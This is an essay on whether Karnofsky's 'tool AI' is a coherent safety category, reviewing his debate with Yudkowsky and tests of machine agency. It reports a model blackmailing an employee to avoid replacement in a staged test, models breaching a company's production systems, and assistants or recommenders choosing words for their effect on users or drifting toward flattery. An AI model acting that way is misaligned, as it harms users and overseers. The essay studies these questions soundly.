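# Whether tool AI is a coherent safety category for systems that adapt to their users

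## The proposal to build AI as a tool

Tool AI is a proposal for getting the benefits of very capable artificial intelligence without building a machine that acts on its own. A tool AI computes something a person wants to know, such as the best route or the likely effect of a drug, and displays the result. The person then decides what to do with it. An agent, by contrast, selects its outputs for their expected effects. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed the idea in 2011 and 2012, and is credited with the term on LessWrong, the discussion site that hosted much of the debate.

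Karnofsky modeled tool AI on a map program, which needs to know very little about its user. Many current assistants store facts about their users, estimate users' moods from their wording and adjust answers accordingly. The original proposal's assumptions determine whether such a system still counts as a tool, and whether calling it one still gives any reason to think it safe.

### The danger in a goal

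Karnofsky was answering a worry raised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky later summarised it as a few theses in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, who published them with his replies (Caplan 2016). According to the orthogonality thesis, a designer can give an intelligent machine almost any goal, so intelligence alone does not make it benevolent. Caplan granted at least that AIs are not "automatically nice". The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. Yudkowsky's example is the paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only goal is that more paperclips exist. Without hating anyone, it would have reason to use people's atoms for paperclips, because leaving people alone would mean fewer paperclips. The same reasoning applies to harmless-sounding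 goals, since most goals are easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off.

If both theses are right, a designer who gets the goal slightly wrong may not get a second try. The Singularity Institute therefore wanted to work out in advance a goal that would be safe to give a superhuman machine. It called this Friendly AI. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the worry and the remedy both assume that the AI is an agent. He pointed to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro, which the institute's supporters often cited to him as proof that advanced AI would have certain goals. The paper's introduction defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world, so the definition already assumes the conclusion.

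### Google Maps and the two instruction sets

Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps. The program scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore the screen. Karnofsky wrote that the software is far better than he is at planning routes, and yet "it has no reason to try to 'trick' me".

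Karnofsky then generalised that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The agent then executes A, whereas the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions also scored well. All the intelligence is in the first step, he argued, so a tool can be as intelligent as an agent. Programmers can write the tool's harmless second step wherever the code lets them separate the two steps, which he thought was true of most or all modern software. For example, IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each.

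Karnofsky argued that the maximisation in step 1 does not give the tool a goal, because the program does not maximise anything in the world. It runs a calculation over fixed data, much as a spreadsheet finds the largest number in a column, and then prints the result. He said it was a category error to speak of such a program as "wanting" something.

### The pseudocode, line by line

A year earlier Karnofsky had written the idea out as a short program, in an email to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute's work. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, call the imagined system the Google Maps AGI, for artificial general intelligence: a machine as capable as a person, or more so, in every domain. It begins:

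`utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input());`

The program uses the user's input to build a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the user would prefer.

`foreach $action in $all_possible_actions`

It goes through a list of candidate actions one at a time. The list stays the same throughout the run.

`$action_outcome = prediction_function($action,$data);`

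The proposed program predicts what would happen if each action were taken, using a fixed set of stored data. It does not gather more data.

`$utility = utility_function($action_outcome);`

The program scores the predicted outcome with the rule from the first line. If the score beats the best so far, the program keeps this action as the new best. After it has gone through the whole list, it has one line left to run.

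`report($leading_action);`

The program displays the winner through an interface that breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

Write x for the user's input, U_x for the utility function built from it, A for the set of actions, D for the data and f for the prediction function. The whole program then computes

`a* = argmax over a in A of U_x( f(a, D) )`

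and prints a*. To make an agent of it, a programmer would replace `report` with a command that carries a* out. Nothing above the last line would change.

Karnofsky asked Tallinn which of the functions worried him, and Tallinn chose the predictor. Tallinn argued that a predictor good enough for this job would itself be a powerful intelligence, and that calling it a function hid every hard question. Karnofsky did not see the predictor as a risk, since people constantly estimate the consequences of actions without performing them.

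Neither man spent long on the first line. Karnofsky described it as "just a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants", and thought that only the predictor had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. But "human-quality" is a demanding standard, because a friend who understands what someone wants relies on shared history, tone of voice and what the person has left out. A program that does as well has to draw on similar evidence, and whatever it stores or computes about the person to do so is a user model. The tool therefore had a user model from the start. This is easy to miss in the 2012 version, where the parameter P is simply given, but the 2011 code has to produce P by making an inference about a human being. If that inference is off, the rest of the program will find the best action for somebody with slightly different wants.

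In an earlier email, Karnofsky described how users could correct a program that misread their goal. The user states a goal, the program returns instructions and a picture of where they lead, and the user adds constraints or changes the goal. With a map, at least, the user can spot a misunderstanding because the route on the screen makes no sense.

### Tools and oracles

People often mistake the proposal for an older one, oracle AI. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle AI as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* traces the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Karnofsky himself described his system as a form of oracle in 2011, but by 2012 he was distinguishing the two. He said the literature pictured an oracle either as a hostile agent locked in a box or as an agent whose carefully designed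 utility function leaves it "wishing" to answer helpfully. Both kinds of oracle have a goal, which a tool was supposed to lack.

The difference matters most for hard questions. Tallinn imagined asking an oracle whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. If the oracle prefers futures in which the question is answered, and knows more physics than its builders, he asked, what would stop it from converting everything within reach into computing hardware? Karnofsky called this a reasonable test for people worried about their oracle, but said his own program would run its calculation and report the result.

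Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* records an argument that the distinction is empty. Very few of the things a system could believe are correct, so a system that answers questions must have some method of selecting the correct ones, and that method is already an optimisation process with a goal. This seems right, but the goal is narrow. A chess program selects good moves from many bad ones without any preference that more chess be played. It is harder to tell whether the goal stays that narrow in a system that engineers train instead of writing by hand, and settling this requires a more precise test of agency than Karnofsky offered.

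### Four conditions

Karnofsky never listed the assumptions that make a tool safe, but his text supports four of them.

| Condition | Karnofsky's words | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The system has no goal of its own | "it has no motivations and no driving utility function of any kind" (Karnofsky) | A motive to mislead the user |
| The system does nothing beyond display | "Summarize this calculation in a user-friendly manner" (Karnofsky) | Harm before anyone has looked |
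| The user supplies the aim | "You tell it your goal" (Karnofsky and Tallinn) | Purposes that nobody chose |
| The user can check the output and reject it | "for me to consider, use and export or discard as I wish" (Karnofsky) | Mistakes that pass unnoticed |

He did not think these made a tool safe in everyone's hands. He told Tallinn that a Google Maps AGI would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user, particularly one willing to let other people impose checks. On this view, the remaining danger comes from the user's aims, which are assumed to exist before the program runs.

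The conditions also depend on one another. If the program misreads the user's aim, the only safeguard is the user's check of the output. That check works only if the display does not mislead her, which Karnofsky inferred from the program's lack of a goal. A user who follows output she cannot judge is executing it for the program, so the missing `execute` command protects her very little.

### A route planner and a question about a job

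In the first example, a route planner, the four conditions hold about as well as they ever do. The user types two addresses and wants to get from one to the other, preferably soon, so the first line of the pseudocode has little to do. She can compare the suggested route with what she knows of the roads, and by evening she will know roughly how good it was.

Another example is a conversational assistant with a memory. Over several months, a user has told it about her manager, her mortgage and a sister who changed careers and is happier for it. One night she writes that she cannot face another week and asks whether she should leave her job.

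The assistant only produces text, so it meets the display condition. But her question does not state what she wants. She might want a way out, permission, or somebody to calm her down, and she may be asking because she has not decided. Both the stored history and the tone of tonight's message would affect the program's estimate of what she wants. Predicting the outcome is also difficult, because how she fares six months after resigning depends partly on how confident she felt when she did it, which the answer can change. She can reject the answer, but she has no road map to check it against. She can compare it only with her own sense of what she wants, which this conversation is helping to form.

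A good friend would do much the same, and nothing in the example shows that the assistant harms her. But the claims that the user supplies the aim and can check the output were almost trivial for the map, and for the assistant they need to be defended.

### Choosing what to show a person

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, listed four components that the pseudocode names but does not explain: the comprehension of the user's utility function, the world-model, the planner and the explanation. On the planner, he argued that no program can loop over all possible actions in a general problem, and that even a map program takes shortcuts through the possible routes. The map program's suggestions therefore reflect its shortcuts as well as its user's aims.

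His deeper objection concerns `report`. Suppose Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move and a user asks why. The true answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If the designers don't want to take answers on faith and require that the user understand the plan, the program must model her, predict how closely her beliefs will match reality after each possible explanation, and "select from among possible explanation-actions on this basis". An explanation is an action that affects the user, and the program chooses it for that effect. Agents choose actions this way, so step 2 brings agency back into the design.

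The program may fail in different ways depending on what it aims for when it picks. For a program that aims at accurate belief, Yudkowsky gave an example adapted from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. If the program aims at a good result whatever the user believes, it may say false things that lead her to act well by its own measure. If it aims at her happiness, talking her into taking drugs would serve that aim. Yudkowsky did not say that any of these failures was certain. The woman with the job could suffer a milder form of the first. If the program tells her that she will regret staying, she may regret it because she was told.

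Karnofsky answered in the comments beneath the reply that the display need not be optimized for any goal. He illustrated this with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent. A program could compute AIXI's best policy, print it with a fixed algorithm not driven by a utility function, and answer questions about the policy's effects with another fixed algorithm, but contain no procedure for carrying it out. People would then inspect the policy and adjust the program until it looked safe. This is a strong reply because a program whose display follows a fixed rule cannot tailor what it shows to influence a particular reader.

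Yudkowsky objected that such a display still has to leave things out, because any action has too many consequences for a user to hear them all. He imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. To include the loss of the music, the display needs some representation of the fact that people value music. A user who asks about a plan's effects is asking about the effects they care about, so the program needs a model of human wants at the output as well as at the input. He conceded that a planner whose thoughts people could read directly, without its having to reason about what humans understand, was "not unthinkable", though hard to build.

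Karnofsky has the stronger argument about the route planner, because engineers can decide once, for all users, that it shows roads and travel times. Developers could similarly have the assistant give every user the same list of considerations about resigning, in the same order. This would largely answer Yudkowsky's objection, but it would also remove most of the reason to ask an assistant that knows the user.

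The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the oracle paper, argued in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that the criteria for a good summary play the same role in a tool as a friendly utility function does in an agent, and are as hard to get right. He added that a plan people would abandon halfway achieves nothing, so a program that ranks plans by results will favour plans so "seductive" that nobody wants to stop. Commenters on his post pointed out that this depends on whether the program scores a plan by what would happen if someone carried it out, or by what would happen if the program displayed it. Being persuasive earns a plan nothing under the first method, but under the second the program chooses its words for their effect on the reader. A commenter on Karnofsky's 2012 text also noticed that its `prediction_function($action,$data)` is compatible with either method. Much of the tool's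 safety depends on which one the programmers build.

### What Karnofsky kept and what he gave up

Much of Karnofsky's confidence came from ordinary software, where developers had repeatedly built interfaces that let people understand and correct calculations nobody could follow in raw form. He thought this was safer and faster than trying to prove a design safe before running it. Yudkowsky answered that most code doesn't give users advice, and that computers reallocate memory without their permission. He also cited the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It combined 107 algorithms, and its recommendations could not easily be explained. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways of seeing why it recommended what it did, but the exchange ended without evidence from either of them.

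Four years later, he had partly changed his mind. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that deep learning made the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to achieve, and that with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what works, an effective agent might be easier and faster to build than an effective tool. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recounts that he had once guessed the tool-agent distinction explained why so few experts shared the institute's fears, but dropped that guess after getting to know the field. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. Others went further, including Gwern, who argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would turn tools into agents. These doubts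 concern whether anyone can or will build a powerful tool, and do not address the assumption in the first line of the pseudocode, that a program can find out what its user wants without changing those wants.

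## Tests for telling a tool from an agent

Karnofsky and his critics disagreed about whether a tool has a goal of its own, but none of them had a procedure for finding out. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several. These often give different answers about the same machine, mostly because they differ in what they count as the machine and what they count as its goal.

Four systems make useful test cases. The first is a thermostat that switches on a heater when the room is colder than its setting. The second and third, described earlier, are the route planner and the assistant with a memory, whose user wonders whether to leave her job. The fourth is a recommender, a program that picks the next video or post for each person and is trained to keep people coming back over months.

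### Predicting a system from its goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how an observer can best predict an object's behavior. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts it from physics and the object's construction. One who takes the intentional stance treats the object "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, and expects it to do whatever those beliefs and desires recommend. On this view, calling something an agent means that the intentional stance is a good way to predict it.

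*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses Dennett's examples of a falling stone and a thermostat. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the parabola directly. The thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour.

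Orseau and his co-authors turned this comparison into a calculation. Write x for the inputs a system has received and y for its outputs. A device description is a rule that maps past inputs and outputs to the next output. An agent description is a utility function, plus the assumption that the system usually picks the action that scores best on it. The observer averages over many descriptions of each type to get M_d and M_g, the probabilities that the device and agent descriptions give to the observed outputs. If both types were equally likely at the start, then

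`P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / ( M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x) )`

The comparison needs a limit on computing time. Without one, a device description can contain a complete planner as a subroutine, so it is never more than a fixed amount longer than the agent description.

One experiment applied this test to a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules could use only the cell in front of the triangle and its last move, and the agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The test classified a triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device. It classified one that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, at odds of roughly 940 to 1. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but it was still classified as an agent because a simple reactive rule would hardly ever get there.

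In the most revealing trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description fitted better if the observer considered only agents that stick to one goal, but the agent description fitted much better once the observer allowed for agents that change their minds. The triangle made the same moves in both cases, so the result depended on which goals the observer considered.

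Karnofsky's example of a tool, a route planner, looks like an agent on this test. Saying that it shows the quickest route predicts what appears on its screen far more briefly than any account of its code. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Its policy network maps a board position to a move, but "it wants to win" describes the network much better than a long list of numerical weights.

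This is less damaging to Karnofsky than it sounds. We can predict what the route planner does by assuming its goal is to display the route with the shortest estimated time. The goal of getting the driver home quickly predicts it badly, because a program with that goal would have a reason to exaggerate the traffic on the roads a stubborn driver prefers, and the route planner doesn't do that. So a system can have a goal in Dennett's sense and still have no motive to mislead anyone, as long as the goal concerns the answer and not the person who reads it.

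The goal of keeping people on the service probably predicts the recommender's choices well, since its developers selected it for doing that. The assistant is harder to classify. A soothing reply to the woman who dreads another week at work fits the goals of answering her well, making her feel better tonight, and getting her to write again tomorrow. Observers will miss the last goal if they never consider it, and even if they do, they may be unable to distinguish it from the others by reading transcripts.

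### Changing the effects of an action

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that luck can look like purpose in a test based on actual behaviour. Suppose a rock is exactly the right size to block a pipe. Its behaviour perfectly fits the goal of stopping the water, but nobody thinks the rock is trying to do anything. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and the water would flow past it.

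Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy here is the whole rule by which a system turns what it observes into what it does. Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

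`pq + (1 - p)(1 - q) = 0.70`

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now let the experimenter change q to 0.1. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change will go left. The same happens if the experimenter leaves the cheese alone and makes the ice so slippery that p falls below one half.

The method can also distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. Suppose the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese. Changes to the ice then no longer affect its choice, so position mattered only as a means. Changes to how the mouse gets its cheese reward still affect its choice even when nothing further depends on that reward, which marks the reward as the goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that, given a fixed set of variables and some assumptions about rationality, their algorithms identify which variables are decisions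 and which are goals.

A thermostat fails this test. If an engineer rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is too cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process passes.

The test for the route planner is to change how drivers respond to it, for example so that they do the opposite of what it recommends. If the planner scores each route by its driving time, it will still show the quickest one. If it scores each display by when the drivers who saw it arrived, it will learn to show the slow road so that they take the fast one. A commenter found this ambiguity in Karnofsky's `prediction_function`, and the test lets an engineer check which kind of planner they have. The first kind does not choose what to show based on how it will influence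 drivers, which is most of what Karnofsky wanted from a tool.

The assistant is harder to classify than the mouse because its wording can change with context even when it isn't trying to influence the user. Kenton and colleagues remark that people are easy to classify as agents partly because an experimenter can tell them that their actions now have different consequences. A language model can also be told, so it can be tested without retraining. Suppose two copies of the assistant have different memories of the woman. In one copy's memory, she has always resolved to resign after hearing that she sounds exhausted. In the other's, the same words have always made her resolve to stay. If the two copies choose different words, and over many such pairs the difference reliably pushes her towards staying, the assistant is choosing words for their effect on her decision. If the wording differs but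 doesn't push her in any consistent direction, the assistant is only responding to context.

As with the thermostat, whether the recommender counts as an agent depends on whether the test is applied to the finished system or to the process that produced it. Kenton and colleagues hold that a policy produced by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once its developers freeze it, but that the training process is. If viewers began to respond differently to outrage or cliffhangers, a frozen recommender would keep recommending the same way, while retraining would produce one that exploits the new responses.

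### Profiles instead of verdicts

Many researchers prefer to measure how much agency a system has rather than test whether it has any. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science and drew four scales from them, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far a system works without outside direction or control. Goal complexity ranges from no goal, through a single direct aim, to aims the system sets for itself. Generality is the range of tasks the system can handle. Efficacy combines the size of a system's effects with the kind of environment it works in, which may be simulated, mediated or physical. In a mediated environment, the system affects the world only through people who interpret its output and act on it.

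Every tool in Karnofsky's sense works in a mediated environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot with no access to other software, an efficacy of 2 because its answers could influence what people think and decide. They gave a Waymo driverless car a 4, but in their matrix, any system with comprehensive influence in a mediated environment also gets a 4. A program that only displays text can therefore score as high as a driverless car if enough people act on the text in important enough matters. Restricting a system to display limits how it can affect the world but doesn't limit the size of its effects.

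However, the low end of the scale puts a thermostat above ChatGPT-3.5, because even a minor impact in a physical environment earns a 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix initial guidance and allow that the weightings may need adjustment. This ranking suggests that they do, at least for anyone worried about influence on people.

Memory also changes a system's profile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that it raises goal complexity, because a system that remembers can carry out a sequence of actions over time. They also say that connecting the same underlying model to tools can change its efficacy. So the assistant that helped the woman in its first week may score differently after six months of conversations, even though the trained model hasn't changed.

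The table compares the tests. The thermostat entries for the first three tests follow Dennett and the tests' designers. Most other entries apply the definitions to systems the designers did not assess, and the scores in the last column are estimates made on that basis.

| System | Is the intentional stance useful? | Which description predicts better? | Would its policy change if its effects did? | Efficacy (E) and goal complexity (GC) |
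|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | Neither | No. With its designers, yes | E 3, GC 1 |
| Route planner | Yes | Agent, with a goal about the display | No, if it scores routes as driven | E 2, GC 2 |
| Assistant with memory | Yes | Depends on the goals considered | Possibly, through its memory | E 2 or 3, GC 3 or 4 |
| Recommender | Yes | Probably agent, with engagement as the goal | No while frozen. With its training, yes | E 3, GC 2 |

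The route planner gets opposite results in the middle columns because the tests measure different things. Orseau's comparison detects any efficient pursuit of a target, even one inside the program, while Kenton's detects only pursuit that responds to what the outputs do in the world. Kenton's test is the relevant one for Karnofsky's argument that a tool has no reason to trick its user, since tricking someone is useful only to a system whose target lies outside the program. The recommender's low goal complexity also shows why a profile can mislead, because a system can do a great deal to its users in pursuit of a single, simple aim such as keeping them on a service.

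### Where the system ends

Two of the "no" entries in the table become "yes" if we count the people or processes that made the system as part of it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every measurement of agency requires this kind of choice. The paper starts from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. An observer has to make a commitment before applying each part of the account, and the paper calls the four commitments together a reference frame.

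Whether a system counts as an agent depends on choices the observer makes, and the most obvious is where to draw the system's boundary. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on the activity. The observer must also choose a set of causal variables to say where an action originates, and Kenton and colleagues accept that their verdicts change with that choice. Attributing goals requires a principle for excluding silly ones, because otherwise a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having the goal of doing so. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count, so one observer will call a fixed policy adaptive because its outputs vary with its inputs, and another will point out that the policy never changes.

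That last ambiguity makes the assistant hard to classify. If the boundary goes around only the trained model, the system is a fixed function from text to text, and the stored facts about the woman's manager and mortgage are just more input. If the boundary also includes the memory, the system behaves differently towards her in June than it did in January because of their interactions in between. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on Kenton's definition. They count adjustment to conversation history as a weaker form of adaptation than changing the model's parameters, and they count the thermostat as having none.

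A third boundary also includes training and deployment. Suppose the developers compare two versions of the assistant and release the one whose users return more often. This process would favour flattery if flattery brought more people back, and bluntness if blunt advice did. The loop passes Kenton's test with returning users as its goal, even though no single reply involves calculating whether the woman will return. Miehling and colleagues argue more generally that researchers who study models in isolation underestimate both the capabilities and the risks of the larger systems those models belong to. In their view, a system can have a degree of agency that none of its parts has, because of how models, people and the environment interact.

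A hammer together with its manufacturer also passes the test, since the manufacturer would change the design if nails became softer. Finding an agent inside a wide boundary is therefore not a warning in itself, but the wide boundary still helps to identify what the process responds to. The hammer's design responds to nails, and the buyer wants the nails driven and can see whether they went in. In the example, the assistant's design responds to whether users come back. Users did not ask anyone to maximise this, and they cannot easily see its influence in a reply. The manufacturer also has to decide on each new design, while an automated training process can make millions of small changes that nobody reviews.

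*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) sets out a formal test that ignores how a machine came about. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot see the full state of the world. A machine passes the test if its internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about such a problem. This may be a reasonable way to study belief, but it is a poor guide to danger, because even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences its surroundings.

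For safety, at least, the choice of frame is much less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues say it is. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, and say that they have not defined a reference frame mathematically and do not know which principles for choosing one are defensible. The woman needs to know whether anything is selecting the assistant's replies for their effect on her, whether during the conversation or in last month's training run. So the boundary should include any process that shapes the replies according to their effect on users. Kenton and colleagues come close to this when they say that the notion of agency needed for detecting goal-directed behaviour often includes the creation process.

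### Whether machines have agency at all

Some scholars think that all of these tests misuse the word "agent". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) cites the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who were already complaining in 1995 that it was hard to give the term a single accepted definition. They separated a weak notion of agency, which requires autonomy, social ability, responsiveness and initiative, from a stronger one that adds human-like properties such as belief and obligation. Much confusion comes from showing that a system is an agent in the weak sense and then drawing conclusions that require the strong sense.

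Philosophers have usually explained action in terms of an agent's mental states and its capacity to act for reasons. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) points out that AI systems are not known to have such mental states, which suggests that they lack genuine agency. The paper still argues against building fully autonomous ones, so it does not assume that a system without genuine agency is safe.

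*Agents Without Agency* takes a more radical position, drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology. It argues that agency exists in relations between people, not in individuals, and cannot be separated from social accountability, so no amount of testing could find it in a machine. This view is useful in practice because it means that anyone unhappy with the assistant's advice should go to the company that built it. It is less useful for deciding in advance whether the assistant will give misleading advice, which was the purpose of Karnofsky's category.

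Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, deny that two recent incidents show rogue agents. In one, a staged safety test, an Anthropic model blackmailed an employee to avoid replacement. In the other, OpenAI models breached the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face. People whose plans keep failing can step back and ask whether the plan makes sense, and doing so makes the plan their own and makes them responsible for it. Language models, they argue, cannot do this. They call the models "plot extenders" because the models continue whatever story their context has started and can never find the story itself absurd. On this view, the incidents reveal a limit to the models' generality, since a truly general intelligence would have questioned the instruction.

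The argument is most useful as a diagnosis. If a model blackmails someone because its context reads like a story in which blackmail comes next, then looking for a hidden desire to survive is a waste of time, and changing the context might prevent the behaviour. But the argument also defines general intelligence to include reflection. The orthogonality thesis allows for machines that are extremely good at reaching goals but never question them, and such machines would be just as dangerous if we didn't call them generally intelligent. A model that only extends a plot can also still influence its users. If an assistant's memory is largely a record of what has kept a lonely person talking, the natural continuation may be to keep doing those things.

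Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, argues that denying that AI systems have any agency can even leave people more exposed. In Crook's view, current systems are neither traditional tools nor full agents. They lack the superficial features people use to recognise an agent, but they process information well enough to undermine people's goals. People are wary of a salesman partly because they can tell he wants something, but a recommender that passes for a neutral list gives them no such cue.

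The deflationary writers may well be right that people have responsibility, reasons and a point of view, and that none of the four machines do. Karnofsky's reasoning is compatible with this because it relies on a claim about what causes a system's outputs, which can be true or false of a machine with no inner life.

### What a graded category can support

Once an engineer has fixed the boundary and the variables, Kenton's test gives a yes-or-no answer to whether the policy responds to a change in its effects. In a real assistant, that response will usually vary in strength. Its answers might shift slightly with evidence about what upsets a user, and strongly with evidence about what confuses her. The difference between a tool and an agent therefore depends on the chosen boundary and, within that boundary, is mostly a matter of degree.

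A graded property can still support a safety claim. Engineers post weight limits on bridges even though no sharp line divides strong bridges from weak ones. But a weight limit applies to a particular bridge and a particular kind of load, while calling an AI system "more of a tool" doesn't specify which parts of the system or which behavior the claim covers. Adding up its scores for autonomy, efficacy and the rest would not help, as the thermostat's rank above ChatGPT-3.5 shows. A usable claim about the assistant would cover the model, its memory and the process that selects new versions, and would set a limit on how much its answers vary with their expected effect on whether the user resigns. Engineers would have to test the claim again after each update, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles change whenever developers add memory, tools or a new way of deploying the model.

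The claim would also have to name the effects it covers, because a limit on every effect would forbid ordinary helpfulness. When the woman says she doesn't follow a point about her pension, a good assistant chooses a different explanation because she is more likely to understand it. By Kenton's test, this is goal-directed influence on her beliefs. The test would detect an effort to make her afraid of losing her pension in the same way. To permit one and forbid the other, a developer has to decide which influences on a person are acceptable, and can't use a test of agency to decide that.

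## Whether technology is neutral

A developer who decides which influences on a user are acceptable builds that decision into the product. Yet people often call a product "just a tool" to deny that it contains such decisions. Their view, known as the neutrality thesis, is that artefacts carry no values of their own, and only their uses are good or bad. For example, a person can use the same hammer to build a house or break a skull.

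Most philosophers of technology now reject the thesis that technology is neutral. Whether their objections also undermine tool AI as a safety category depends on what people mean by "just a tool" and which of those meanings the critics have refuted.

### Looking for the values in a blueprint

The philosopher Joseph Pitt wrote the fullest defence of the thesis that technology is neutral. In *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, Pitt (2014) states its strong form, that technological artefacts "do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values". He defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of some state of affairs, which motivates them to act. Only people endorse things, so this definition nearly settles the question by itself. Pitt admits that winning this way would be cheating, and offers further arguments.

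The best-known example concerns the overpasses that the planner Robert Moses built above the parkways of Long Island, New York. In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that Moses had made them too low for buses, to keep black residents who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Pitt asks his critics to point to the value in the drawings of an overpass. They can point to the height, but it is one of many numbers in the drawings, along with the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks it as a prejudice. In the finished structure he sees bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh.

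Pitt also asks whose values an artefact would embody. The football stadium at his university may mean prestige to the university's president and a path to a professional career to the players, but it is the same stadium for all of them. A designer's intentions also do not control what follows from a design. If the low overpasses led a manufacturer to build lower and cheaper buses, the buses would not embody Moses's prejudice.

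*Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels 2023) distinguishes this strong thesis from a weaker one, that artefacts embody values but these always conflict and cancel out. Pitt gives the best argument for something close to the weaker thesis. Every artefact results from many decisions, and every decision involves values. Even an engineer who asks whether a cheaper way of casting a concrete ceiling is safe has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how she weighs safety against cost. Pitt concludes that so many values go into an artefact that "we might as well say it is value neutral".

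Heyndels doubts that anyone can make sense of adding and subtracting values like this. The weak thesis is also least plausible for a system that developers train on a single measure. Hundreds of people with different values may work on a recommender, but if they release whichever version gets the most viewing time, their disagreements don't average out. They keep whatever raises viewing time, including features that most of them dislike.

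### Bridges, dikes and benches

The strong thesis says that artefacts cannot embody values, so a single possible counterexample would refute it. As Heyndels points out, this means Winner's argument does not depend on the disputed facts. Historians have questioned whether Moses had the motive that Winner attributed to him, but a planner could certainly build such a bridge with that motive. Winner also thought that some technologies are political regardless of who designs them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* gives nuclear energy as an example, because it seems to require an authoritative management structure.

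The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes prefer the example of a sea dike, which Miller discusses in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* It is hard to describe a dike's function of holding back the sea without mentioning safety, whereas a knife's function is cutting, which may or may not contribute to somebody's health. On their account, an artefact embodies a value if its designed features can serve that value and its designers intended them to.

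The requirement of intention is a problem because a design can make an outcome likely even if nobody intended it. Michael Klenk, another critic of neutrality, therefore looks at what an artefact enables people to do. An assault rifle makes killing easy, which is a reason to object to it whatever its designer intended. This account allows an artefact's values to change as people find new uses for it. But it has to treat enabling as a matter of degree, since ordinary household objects can also be used to kill.

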